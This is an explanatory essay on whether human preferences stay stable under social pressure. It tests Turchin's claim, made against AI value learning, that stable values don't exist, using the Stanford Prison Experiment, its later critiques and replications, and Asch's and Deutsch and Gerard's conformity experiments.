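# Situational instability of human preferences: how social pressure moves behaviour away from declared values

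## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

The situational instability of human preferences is the tendency of people's choices to shift when their social surroundings change, even when their stated values stay the same. Social psychologists know it mainly from experiments in which a researcher changes one feature of a situation, such as who is watching or who gives the orders, and counts how many people then act differently. Economists study it as inconsistent choice. It also comes up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because a system can follow human values only if people have them.

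Alexey Turchin, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, put forward a strong version of the claim in a 2019 post, "AI Alignment Problem: 'Human Values' Don't Actually Exist". Turchin granted that preferences are easy to measure. People asked whether they prefer apples to oranges, or one political party to another, give fairly consistent answers, and their choices mostly match those answers, with exceptions that researchers treat as noise. But Turchin argued that researchers get this stability by studying psychologically stable people in a stable society under controlled conditions. When someone deliberately disrupts the situation, "human preferences play a small role in actual human behavior". As evidence, Turchin described how social pressure leads people to act against both their declared preferences and their observed past behaviour, with the Stanford Prison Experiment as the leading example.

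Turchin was criticising value learning, the plan to build an AI system that works out what people want from what they say and do. Turchin argues that this plan assumes a person's choices could be predicted from a finite, stable set of facts about them. If no such set exists, the system has nothing to converge on.

The assumption that preferences are stable is built into inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method in which a program watches someone act and searches for the reward function (a rule that scores each action in each circumstance) that would explain those actions. The method also assumes that the person acts nearly optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this second assumption by modelling a learner who starts out clumsy and improves, like a viewer who tries several genres of film before discovering a taste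 for thrillers. The learner still has one true reward function throughout, and only their skill in pursuing it changes. The model therefore doesn't cover a person who wants different things around different people, unless its designers include the people present in the circumstances.

Others share Turchin's worry. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, complain that much AI research "quietly assumes" that people have ready-made preferences and that choice merely reveals them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, find the same assumption among developers, who take a fixed set of values or preferences as the target, and in personal assistants, which take whatever they have inferred about a user so far. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the methods that tune language models on human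 preferences, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the dependence of values on context to future work. Much of this work concerns drift over months or generations, whereas Turchin worries about changes from one situation to the next.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) takes the opposite view, concluding that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". But that conclusion comes from research on social preferences, which has relied on a handful of experimental games, and a game with fixed payoffs is the kind of controlled setting that Turchin distrusts. Both views could be right about their own settings.

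### The terms, at one dinner table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest named Erna, who can have either the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing for dessert. She takes nothing because she is polite, but she would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. With a few invented details, her case can illustrate every term the argument needs.

A **declared value** is something a person says is important to them as a guide to how to act. Erna, for example, often says this about honesty. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who built a widely used survey of such values, defines values in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. On this view, honesty may be relevant at work, in sport, with family or with strangers.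 The definition includes the disputed claim that values hold across situations. If Erna were honest only with close friends, her honesty would be something narrower than a value under this definition.

On the afternoon of the dinner, a friend asks Erna whether she would rather finish the meal with an apple or without one. She says she would rather have one. This is a **stated preference**, a person's answer when asked which option they want or would choose. The friend then asks what she would say if only one apple were left and the host asked whether she wanted it. Erna replies that she would say yes. This is a **self-forecast**, a statement of what a person would do in a described situation. The two can differ, since someone might want the apple and correctly forecast that they won't take it.

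At dinner the host offers round the last apple, and Erna says she is full. She says this because of **social pressure**, which here means the expected approval, disapproval, orders or example of other people, when these affect a choice. Nobody at the table objects to her having the apple, but her guess about what they would think is enough to make her decline.

An observer who saw only what Erna took would try to infer her **revealed preference**, the ranking of options implied by a person's actual choices. Under the simplest rule in the encyclopedia, one option ranks at least as high as another if the person ever picks it when the other is available. When offered only the last apple, Erna takes nothing, so taking nothing ranks at least as high as taking the apple. When there is also an orange, she takes the apple, so taking the apple ranks at least as high as taking nothing. The observer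 must therefore conclude, wrongly, that Erna is indifferent between the two.

Most evenings she eats at home beside a full basket, with nobody waiting for the fruit. Those evenings have **situational stability**: the social surroundings of the choice stay much the same each time. A month's record of them would suggest a firm and predictable liking for apples. The liking may be real, but the record alone can't separate its effect from that of the kitchen. Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error* gives students a similar example. A psychology instructor seems outgoing to a class that only ever sees the instructor teach, but may be rather shy at a professional meeting. Turchin suspects that a great deal of measured preference is like this.

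### Four claims in one sentence

Turchin's sentence is easy to read in several ways, and the differences matter. Here are four claims that a reader might take from it, arranged by how much of the ordinary picture of people each would overturn:

1. *Influence*: social pressure changes what people do.
2. *Surprise*: social pressure changes what people do more than they predict.
3. *Small role*: preferences explain little of what people do.
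4. *No values*: stable values do not exist.

Turchin's wording amounts to the claim that values play a small role in behaviour, and the title of the post to the stronger claim that people have no values. The evidence that behaviour changes with social pressure bears directly only on whether social pressure influences behaviour. Reaching either claim from there takes further steps, and each could fail.

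Social pressure can change people's behaviour without surprising them. Erna may know that she never takes the last of anything, and tell her friend so. Pressure would then change her behaviour exactly as much as she expects. Many situational effects are just as predictable. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in the queue at a government office, an example from W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, and almost everybody would predict it.

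People can badly underestimate social pressure even when preferences play a large role in what they do. Imagine 100 guests who all take an apple from a full basket. Ninety predict that they would also take the last apple, but only 60 do when faced with it. The guests have badly underestimated the pressure, yet those 60 may be exactly the 60 who like apples most. If so, pressure raised how much a guest had to want the apple before taking it, but who took it still depended entirely on preference.

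Psychologists usually measure how much preferences "explain" behaviour with a correlation, written *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures are related. At 1 or -1, the relation is a perfect straight line, and the sign shows whether the two measures rise together or one falls as the other rises. At 0, there is no linear relation. Most real correlations are well short of the extremes. For example, W. W. Norton gives a correlation of only -0.34 between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature, even though mountains are well known to be cold.

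A correlation between people's behaviour in two situations doesn't measure how much the general level changes. If three people speak 50, 40 and 30 words a minute at a party, and 10, 8 and 6 in the queue, everyone's talking has fallen by four fifths, which is a large effect of the situation. The correlation between the two sets of numbers is still exactly 1, because the differences between the three people have kept their proportions. A large effect of the situation therefore doesn't imply a small effect of the person, since the first is how far the whole group moves and the second is where each person stands within it.

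Turchin relies here on Ross and Nisbett's *The Person and the Situation*, a classic social psychology textbook that puts a ceiling of about 0.3 on one such correlation. That ceiling applies to personality traits, for instance how well an honesty test predicts who will cheat in a game, and whether Erna wants the apple is a different measurement. Early in their careers, Ross and Nisbett considered the idea that the order people see in one another is mostly an illusion, but they gave it up. They now think that the predictability of everyday life is mostly real, and that intuition fails when people leave their usual settings. One can evidently fully accept that situations influence people in surprising ways, doubt that traits predict much in new situations, and still not conclude that people have no stable character.

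The last step, concluding that people have no values, is the largest. A person can hold a stable value and act against it when another value matters more in that situation. In Schwartz's account, the trade-off among all the relevant values guides an act, and his list includes both honesty and politeness. When Erna tells her host that she is full, she puts politeness before honesty. A researcher who compared how highly guests rate honesty with what they tell their hosts might find almost no correlation, even if honesty is still a stable value for Erna and the reason she returns the extra change a shopkeeper gives her the next morning.

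To bridge this gap, Turchin assumes that values would actually exist only if someone could pinpoint a region of the brain that holds them explicitly as rules. This premise doesn't come from the experiments, and it seems far too demanding. A speaker's knowledge of grammar would probably fail the same test, yet few people infer that English speakers have no stable grammar. Elsewhere in the post, Turchin takes the milder position that values are useful descriptions, good for perhaps 80 per cent of a person's choices but unreliable in extreme cases, such as a choice about who is to die. This limits the small-role claim to unusual situations, which makes it much more defensible. The claim still has most of its importance for AI safety, because the decisions Turchin fears handing to a machine, like whether to upload human minds, are unusual ones.

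### What a test of surprise needs

A single well-made experiment could tell us more about the surprise claim than about any of the other three, but it requires more than people tend to assume. Someone has to state a forecast before the outcome is known. If the friend waits until the day after to ask, Erna may well say that she never expected to take the apple. But asking beforehand can change what she does, because after announcing that she would say yes, she may say yes to keep her word.

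Researchers can avoid this problem by asking other people from the same pool as the guests to make the forecasts from a description of the dinner, without attending it. If students forecast for middle-aged guests instead, their mistakes might show only that they don't know many middle-aged people. The drawback of using a separate group is that researchers can compare only percentages and can't tell which individuals misjudged themselves.

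The researcher then tosses a coin to assign each guest to one of two groups. Guests who get heads are offered the last apple while the table watches, and guests who get tails are offered a full basket with nobody watching. The coin toss is unrelated to manners, appetite or upbringing, so with enough guests the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. With only a handful, chance alone could put the polite guests in one group. Comparing people who happen to attend formal dinners with people who eat at home could not isolate the effect of pressure, because those who go to formal dinners may be politer to start with. If there are enough randomly assigned guests and one group takes far fewer apples than the other, pressure is the only good explanation left.

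The researcher must then watch what people do. Guests' later reports of their own conduct are only more statements, and the study is testing whether statements match behaviour.

The test also needs forecasts for both dinners, because the surprise claim holds only if the actual drop between them is larger than the forecast drop. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95 per cent of guests forecast taking an apple from the full basket and 90 per cent forecast taking the last one, but only 65 per cent and 60 per cent actually do. The guests overestimated how many of them would take an apple at either dinner, but they correctly predicted that pressure would lower the figure by five points. If they had been asked only about the last apple, the gap between 90 and 60 per cent would have looked like a failure to foresee pressure.

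In a famous experiment that Ross and Nisbett retell, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to give a practice sermon, on a route that passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 10 per cent of those who thought they were late stopped to help, compared with about 63 per cent of those with time to spare. This is strong evidence that the situation influenced the students, though the pressure came partly from lack of time rather than from other people. To show that the result was surprising, researchers would need to compare those percentages with forecasts for both conditions, made by the same students or others like them.

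Even a large number of such experiments would need careful interpretation, because the well-known ones are selected for large and unexpected effects. Ross and Nisbett explain that researchers in this tradition look for a feature of the situation that they think will matter and that most laypeople will overlook. They publish the study if the effect appears, but it tends to go unpublished if it doesn't, and Ross and Nisbett suggest that failed manipulations are common. The well-known experiments can therefore establish that people sometimes misjudge social pressure badly, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Turchin makes a claim about frequency when he uses the word "consistently" to describe what such experiments show.

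## What does the Stanford Prison Experiment show?

Turchin's leading example took place in August 1971, in the basement of Stanford University's psychology building. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo and two graduate students, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks, wanted to know why prisons turn brutal. People tended to blame the character of the guards or the prisoners. Watching a real prison can't show whether they are right, because an observer can't separate the effect of the place from the effect of the people in it. The three researchers therefore built their own prison and filled it with ordinary students.

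Haney, Banks and Zimbardo (1972, *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*) advertised in a newspaper for men to join a study of "prison life" at $15 a day, and 75 replied. Using questionnaires and interviews, they chose the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in anti-social behaviour, then randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Two spare prisoners were never needed and a spare guard withdrew just before the start, so the results cover ten prisoners and eleven guards.

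The city police arrested the prisoners at home without warning, on suspicion of burglary or armed robbery, and fingerprinted them at the station. At the mock prison, staff stripped them and sprayed them with deodorant as if they had lice. Each prisoner wore a numbered smock with no underwear, a cap made from a nylon stocking and a chain on one ankle. The prisoners stayed in the prison around the clock, while the guards worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and then went home. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, and carried whistles and wooden batons. Zimbardo acted as the prison's superintendent and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, as its warden. They banned physical violence and asked the guards to keep reasonable order. The researchers planned to run the prison for two weeks but stopped after six days.

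### Six days of records

The researchers released five of the ten prisoners before the study ended early. Four had suffered deep depression, crying, rage and acute anxiety, beginning as early as the second day, and the fifth had developed a rash that the researchers attributed to stress. When the study ended, the remaining prisoners were delighted, but most of the guards seemed unhappy. No guard had ever arrived late for a shift, and some had stayed extra hours without pay.

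Two judges not involved in the study scored 25 videotaped incidents. They found that guards directed 27 of the 32 threats and 61 of the 67 insults at prisoners. They saw only one act of help, from one prisoner to another. Insults also seem to have become more frequent, rising from 0.3 per unit of time in two of the first line-ups to 5.7 in two of the last.

We can't tell from these figures what a typical hour was like. The researchers taped only about 12 hours in six days, and they admit that they tended to film the dramatic moments and lost some of their objectivity as they became more involved. But they also filmed a rebellion, when the prisoners had good reason to insult the guards, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance.

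The guards differed a good deal. Some were tough but fair, some invented cruelties of their own, and a few hardly used their power at all. The researchers judged that at least a third of the eleven guards, or about four people, had become far more aggressive than anyone would ordinarily predict in a simulation. The evening shift gave orders more than twice as often as the other shifts, although all the guards had the same uniform and powers.

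### Was the role enough?

In *A Study of Prisoners and Guards in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo (1973) argued that the guards at first reacted to threats from the prisoners, but that their later aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and holding the power that came with it. On this account, the guards had only minimal guidance and worked out the rest for themselves. The study became famous because it seemed to show that being in the wrong job is enough to make a decent person cruel, even without cruel orders.

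Thibault Le Texier, a French social scientist, later went through the study's archive at Stanford and interviewed about half of the participants. He found far more guidance than the researchers had reported. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel combined his findings with a recording from the archive to argue for a different explanation.

The staff began guiding the guards the day before the prisoners arrived. Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear, and a feeling among the prisoners that "the system, you, me" controlled their lives completely. Jaffe then held a five- or six-hour session in which he told the guards to give orders rather than make requests. When one guard worried about the problems that "some of these sadisms" might cause, Jaffe replied that the staff could get prisoners to a health centre very fast.

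A few months before the experiment, Jaffe and two classmates had simulated a prison in their dormitory for a course that Zimbardo taught. Haney and colleagues wrote that the guards and the warden developed the prison's rules, but according to Haslam and colleagues, 11 of the 17 rules were copied from Jaffe's student project and most of the others were adapted from it.

The researchers also kept giving directions once the prison was running. One guard wrote afterwards that Jaffe or Zimbardo had told him to take a hard line on Wednesday because the guards had been lenient on Tuesday. Another remembered Jaffe telling guards to blow their whistles outside the cells in the middle of the night, and credited him with "very good sado-creative ideas".

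Some guards thought they were helping with the research. One said that the experiment would be useless unless the guards acted something like guards, and that his own behaviour was part of finding out how people react to oppression. Another told the researchers that the guards were "kind of like the employees". Haney and colleagues had written in 1972 that the guards generally believed the study was about the prisoners. A guard who believed this could see himself as staff and harassing prisoners as part of the job.

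David Eshelman, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne", had a simpler explanation: he was acting. He said that he had modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. He was a drama student and put on a fake Texas accent, as the sociologist Augustine Brannigan recounts in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*

Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter expects, and which may lead them to act accordingly. In 1975, Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi argued that such cues could explain much of the behaviour at Stanford, especially the guards'. The original researchers had conceded that the cues had some influence, so they looked for moments when the cues were weak. They learned after the study that guards had often harassed prisoners more when alone with them and out of range of the recording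 equipment, for instance on the way to the toilet. One guard decided to keep a prisoner in the solitary-confinement closet all night, which broke the guards' own rules, and tried to hide this from the researchers because he thought they were too soft.

The closet incident is hard to explain as a performance, since a guard who only wanted to please the researchers wouldn't have hidden his harshness from them. But it doesn't show that the role alone made him harsh, because the guards had been hearing since before the first shift that the prison depended on their being tough.

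The researchers also reported that 90 per cent of the prisoners' private conversation was about the prison, and took this as a sign that the prisoners were no longer just playing a part. This seems much weaker evidence, because men who spend all day in a small cell and need permission to use the toilet will probably talk about food and guards whether or not they are playing a part.

### The meeting with Guard 7

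Haslam and colleagues argue that people are more likely to take on a cruel role when a leader persuades them that they belong to a group with a worthy cause, and that the cause requires them to be harsh. On this explanation, which they call *identity leadership*, people don't take on such roles automatically.

Their main evidence is a recording of Jaffe talking to Guard 7, who had been standing back while others dealt with the prisoners. Guard 7 said that he wasn't very tough and that, if it were up to him, he would do nothing and let things cool off. Jaffe answered that every guard had to be a "tough guard" and that the experiment would fail if the guards did. He also appealed to Guard 7's politics. The two men agreed that the prison system was rotten, and Jaffe explained that the researchers needed guards who behaved badly because they hoped to press for reform by showing the world what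 happens when guards do.

Haslam and colleagues also counted 57 uses of "we", "us" or "our" by Jaffe, or about one every 30 words. Winning candidates in Australian elections have used these words about once every 79 words. The comparison is loose, because two people discussing a shared task will naturally say "we" more often than a politician giving a speech. Jaffe's requests are much better evidence, and they are very hard to reconcile with the claim that the researchers left the guards to work out their role alone.

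Jaffe never won Guard 7 over. Haslam and colleagues say that the study was too small and too poorly controlled to show that the researchers' leadership caused the cruelty, and that the guards might have been cruel anyway. Their more limited claims seem right: the researchers tried to lead the guards in this way, several guards noticed, and the evidence fits this account better than the idea that the guard role alone was enough to make them cruel.

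### The defence

Zimbardo and Haney both answered their critics in 2018. In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, Zimbardo accepts that Jaffe asked a guard to be tougher, but considers this mild compared with the pressure real wardens put on their officers. He adds that no guard was domineering during the first two shifts, despite Jaffe's request. On the second day the prisoners rebelled, a guard declared them "dangerous", and several guards then became much harsher. Zimbardo also argues that the instructions can't explain the cruelty, because some guards stayed kind throughout, and he concludes that the cruel ones acted on their own initiative.

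The argument from the kind guards counts equally against Zimbardo's own account. If their kindness shows that the instructions weren't enough to make a guard cruel, it also shows that the role wasn't enough, because they had the same role. And if one guard chooses cruelty on his own initiative while another on the same shift doesn't, some difference between the two men presumably mattered. The point about the rebellion is stronger because it explains why the guards became harsher when they did. But the cause would then be a fight between two groups, not just the role of guard.

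Haney writes in *Statement by Craig Haney* that the guards were certainly not following any orders from him to be harsh. When he told them to treat the prisoners more humanely, some pushed back, though they knew he was one of the researchers. Together with the closet incident, this is the best evidence that some guards went further than the researchers wanted. But the staff clearly didn't all give the guards the same message, and Haney's testimony about his own conduct doesn't change what Jaffe said on the recording.

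The two sides also disagree about whether the first prisoner to leave had a real breakdown, and nobody is likely to settle the question now. Douglas Korpi, prisoner 8612, has said he faked it to get out. Haney, who released him after about 36 hours, remembers him shaking, screaming and crying, and doesn't believe he was pretending. Zimbardo points out that Korpi has told several versions of the story, and that in one he called his time as a prisoner the most upsetting experience of his life.

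It may matter more that a prisoner could have had a reason to fake a breakdown. According to Brannigan, who draws on Le Texier's research, Stanford's ethics committee seems to have required the researchers to release anyone who wanted to leave, without asking for an explanation. The researchers instead told prisoners that they couldn't simply quit and had to apply to a parole board.

An observer can infer what someone prefers only from a choice among options that the person believes they have. The researchers asked five prisoners whether they would give up all their pay in return for parole, and three said yes. When the prisoners heard that the staff would have to discuss it, all five got up quietly and let a guard take them back to their cells. Haney and colleagues found this remarkable because the prisoners had come for the money and no longer wanted it, so they could have quit. The researchers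 concluded that the situation had taken control of them. But if the prisoners had been told that they couldn't quit, returning to their cells doesn't show that they chose to stay.

In September 2018, Zimbardo and Haney signed a joint statement with two of their main critics, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher. The statement, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018), describes the Stanford study as a "one-trial demonstration" and not a traditional experiment. The four signatories agree that what happened depended on many factors, including roles, leadership, group pressure and individual differences. The account Zimbardo signed is much more modest than the one in which the uniform and its power were sufficient. The signatories also say they have no definitive evidence that any of them committed fraud.

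Le Texier didn't sign the statement, and the subtitle of his book on the study is *History of a Lie*. After Zimbardo died in October 2024, Brannigan concluded that the main paper can't be retracted, because the journal that published it closed in 1978. He hopes for more responsible textbooks instead. In his Retraction Watch essay, he repeats the mistaken criticism that the study had no tests of statistical significance. The 1972 report has many. The study's bigger weakness is that the researchers began with no specific hypotheses, so they could find meaning in almost any pattern.

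### Other mock prisons

The Stanford researchers ran one simulated prison, once. Testing whether the role alone makes guards cruel would require several such prisons, in which the guards have the same role but different instructions.

Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams did roughly this in Australia and published the results in 1979. They recruited 60 men who had full-time jobs, no experience of prisons and normal scores on psychological tests. One of their mock prisons had an authoritarian regime that followed the routine of a medium-security Australian prison. In others, guards and prisoners called each other "Mr", and in one the guards learned to get to know the prisoners and involve them in decisions about rules and activities. Only the authoritarian regime led to hostility like that at Stanford.

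Both sides cite the Australian study. Zimbardo quotes its conclusion that hostile relations in prisons come mainly from the regime and not from the personal characteristics of inmates and officers. Haslam and colleagues stress that the guards became hostile only when their instructions were authoritarian. These readings are compatible, because the instructions were part of the regime. The Australian study is better evidence than Stanford that situations influence behaviour, because the guards' behaviour changed when the experimenters changed the situation. It is also evidence against the idea that being a guard is enough to make people cruel.

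Reicher and Haslam ran their own mock prison in December 2001, which the BBC filmed for television. In *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, they report dividing 15 men at random into guards and prisoners for eight days. The guards never identified with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. The men then set up a community of equals, which also failed. By the end, some were trying to impose a harsh new regime, and resistance to it was weakening.

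Zimbardo doesn't accept this as a replication, and in the joint statement Reicher and Haslam agreed that it wasn't a direct one. He mainly objects that the participants wore microphones and knew that their families and colleagues would see them on television. Reicher and Haslam designed and ran the study themselves, but a national audience is a powerful source of social pressure and may well have made the guards gentler.

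Zimbardo also suggests that the result could be further evidence for the power of the situation, in this case reality television. That may be true, but if cruel guards and timid guards both count as evidence for the power of the situation, then no behaviour by guards could count against it. The idea can be tested only if someone says in advance which features of a situation matter and what they will lead people to do.

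In another follow-up, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland examined who volunteers for such studies. They placed two advertisements in campus newspapers, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and one for "a psychological study". Like Zimbardo, they screened out applicants with mental health problems or a criminal or anti-social background. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Can good people really turn bad?* that the 30 remaining volunteers for the prison study scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, manipulativeness and social dominance, and lower on empathy and altruism, than the 61 volunteers for the other study.

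This can't explain why the Stanford guards behaved differently from the prisoners, because all of them had answered the same advertisement before the researchers assigned their roles at random. It could help explain why the guards were so harsh. A prison staffed by people who had answered the plainer advertisement might have been milder. But the researchers measured eight personality traits, including empathy, and both groups scored on average near the middle of the male population. If the volunteers were unusual, it was probably in ways that those scales didn't capture.

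### What it says about values

Turchin uses the study as an example of people acting against their declared preferences. To check this, we would need to know what the guards had declared. The researchers gave them personality tests but don't report asking what they valued or how they thought a guard should treat a prisoner. Zimbardo says that none of the participants wanted to be a guard, but this doesn't show how they hoped to behave if they became one. Learning that many of the participants were pacifists wouldn't help much either, unless we also knew which of them had become guards and whether those were the cruel ones.

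In two cases we do know what a guard wanted. Guard 7 said he would rather not be tough, and he didn't become tougher after his superior spent a whole meeting urging him to change. Another guard dropped out after the orientation because he objected to the way the prisoners would be treated and expected "too much harassment". Both men acted on their stated preferences under pressure. Two cases can't show what the other guards were like, and these two probably attracted attention because they were awkward for the researchers. But the man who dropped out is probably the spare guard whom Haney and colleagues mention in passing, and if so, their results leave out the clearest example of a guard following his values.

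The cruel guards also may not have been acting against their preferences. One of them said afterwards that "power can be a great pleasure". He may always have liked power but had little chance to exercise it as a student. The guards who thought they were serving science or prison reform were also acting on a value, even if they chose a bad way to serve it. Erna likewise acted on a value when she put politeness before honesty.

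The milder guards are a better example of what Turchin describes. One said that when other guards did something that bothered him, he would usually leave and take another duty. A guard who was upset by the prisoners' suffering thought about asking to become a prisoner himself, but never did. According to Zimbardo, none of the good guards ever intervened to stop the others' cruelty. Guards who disapproved of what they saw but said nothing because their colleagues would have disapproved of them were giving way to social pressure.

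Of the four claims that a reader might take from Turchin, the study best supports the one about influence. Because chance decided who became a guard, the large differences between guards and prisoners are good evidence that the assignment changed how the men behaved. The prisoners' mood also improved sharply as soon as they heard that the study was over. But every guard received the same uniform, powers, orientation and urging from the staff, and there was no comparison group of guards under less pressure, so the researchers can't tell how much of the guards' behaviour came from social pressure and how much from the rest of the role. The eleven guards also weren't independent tests, because the most hostile man on each shift set the tone for the others, so the researchers in effect observed a single case, one prison.

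The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that preferences play a small role. Haney and colleagues wrote that personality and attitudes accounted for "an extremely small part of the variance" in how people reacted. But they had deliberately chosen men who were alike, and a characteristic that barely varies within a group can't explain much of the difference in how its members react. The researchers recognised this problem and wrote that they couldn't rule out an important effect of personality.

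Even in this uniform group, prisoners who scored higher on a test of authoritarianism, which measures attachment to conventional values and deference to authority, tended to stay in the study longer. The correlation was about 0.9. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong less than once in 200 attempts. But there were only about ten prisoners, and the researchers had ten such scores for each of them. If they tried all ten, chance would produce at least one correlation this strong up to about one time in 20. Still, such a strong link between attitudes and conduct is surprising in the leading example of how little attitudes matter.

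The experiment surprised the researchers. Haney admits that they underestimated the power of the environment and had no plan for a prisoner who broke down. But they didn't ask the participants, or anyone like them, to predict what would happen. Banuazizi and Movahedi came closest to doing this when they described the procedure to students who hadn't taken part, most of whom expected hostile guards. The researchers thought that only about a third of the real guards had become unusually aggressive, so anyone who expected hostility from guards in general was, if anything, too pessimistic.

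This counts against the study as evidence that pressure moves people further than they expect. It also supports the critics' point about demand characteristics, because if outsiders could guess how the guards were likely to behave, the guards probably could too. But a student might expect most guards to be hostile and still feel sure that he would be kind, so a forecast about guards in general doesn't show what people expect of themselves.

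## What do the conformity and obedience experiments show?

Two older series of experiments compared people under more and less social pressure, a comparison missing at Stanford. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines, and in the early 1960s Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger electric shocks. Both kept the task nearly the same across versions and changed who else was present and what those people said or did. We can therefore read their results as measurements of how far behaviour moves when the pressure changes.

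### Lines on a card

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, sat seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them two white cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three. The students said aloud, in turn, which of the three lines matched the single line. The wrong lines differed from it in length by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who judged them alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time.

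All but one of the students were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they agreed on a wrong answer. The one real participant sat in the next-to-last seat, so he heard almost everyone else's answer before giving his own. Asch (1956) explains in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the full report of the study, that he told his helpers not to argue with the participant, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. Even with this mild treatment, 36.8 per cent of the 123 participants' answers on those 12 rounds followed the majority's mistake.

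Participants under the same pressure behaved very differently. About a quarter never gave in, while 5 per cent always did, according to The Psychologist. Participants generally kept doing what they had done at the start, whether that was resisting or giving in, so some lasting difference between them evidently mattered.

Critics complain that textbooks leave out how often people resisted the majority. Most answers went against it, but in a survey reported by The Psychologist, only one of 20 American textbooks gave the percentage that did. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of social psychology's gloomy view of people, makes the same complaint. This is fair if the question is whether people usually stand up to a group. Measuring the effect of pressure, though, means comparing the 36.8 per cent error rate with the rate for people judging alone, which is more than 35 points lower.

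Asch then varied the number of opponents each participant faced. A single opponent had little effect, with participants accepting his wrong answer 3.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 13.6 per cent with two opponents and 31.8 per cent with three, but 15 opponents had no more effect than three.

Having an ally made a much bigger difference than facing a smaller crowd. When one other person gave the right answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9 per cent in a version where the ally always chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's. Participants felt warmly towards a truthful ally but denied that he was the reason for their independence, though the error rates suggest that he was.

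In another version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. While he answered correctly, 18 of 27 participants made no errors. After he switched, participants gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. These versions are especially valuable because each participant judged the same sort of lines a few minutes apart, and his values presumably didn't change in that time.

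Asch also recorded something close to a declared value. Nearly all his participants agreed that independence was better than conformity, and one of the three colleges he recruited from had trained its students to form their own convictions and stand up for them. But participants said this to the man who had just tested their independence, and few people would tell him they preferred to conform. Those who had given in also underestimated how often they had done it, so some probably thought they had lived up to the value better than they had.

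### Two reasons to follow a group

A participant who repeats the majority's answer may think the majority is right, or he may know it is wrong and not want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under **informational influence**, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under **normative influence**, a person does what others expect, usually to win their approval or avoid their disapproval.

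In these experiments, the group pulls a participant away from what he values only if he gives an answer he believes is false. A participant who honestly decides that his eyes have deceived him is still trying to give the right answer. He is like someone who sees a clear sky but takes an umbrella because everybody else in the street is carrying one. That person still wants to stay dry and has only changed their mind about how likely they are to get wet.

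In interviews, Asch's participants gave different reasons for going along with the group. Some had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others thought their disagreement with the group revealed some defect in themselves, which they had to hide. A few didn't want to spoil his results, so they were responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted (demand characteristics) as well as to the group.

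One way to separate the two influences is to let people answer in private. They still hear the group, so any informational influence should remain, but they no longer have to fear its reaction. Macmillan's *Concept Practice* states that Asch's participants almost always gave the correct answer when they could answer privately. This points strongly to normative influence.

Deutsch and Gerard found a much smaller effect. They tested 101 students at New York University, some face to face with the group and some behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. The group was wrong on 24 rounds, and participants followed it on an average of 7.08 when face to face and 5.92 when behind partitions. The comparison is a poor test of real privacy, because many of those behind partitions hadn't realised that the others couldn't tell who was answering.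 As far as participants knew, the others could also still see that somebody had disagreed.

In another variation, Deutsch and Gerard had some participants write down their own answer before they learned what the group thought. Face to face, these participants followed the group on about 2.5 rounds or fewer, compared with 7 for those who wrote nothing down. Both sets of participants heard the same answers from the group, so if most people had followed it because they trusted its eyesight, writing something down first shouldn't have made so much difference. Writing could have made them look at the lines more carefully, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect was weaker when participants wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, so that nobody else could see it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that even writing on an unsigned sheet of paper, which participants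 were going to throw away, had felt like a public commitment.

They also promised some participants a pair of Broadway tickets each if their group was among the five most accurate out of 20. Participants in these groups followed the majority on an average of 12.47 rounds, more than twice as many as other participants behind partitions, and about half of them mentioned an obligation to the other members. But every wrong answer counted against the group, so anyone who trusted his own eyes could have helped the others most by disagreeing with them. Perhaps the prize made participants trust their partners more, or disagreeing felt disloyal.

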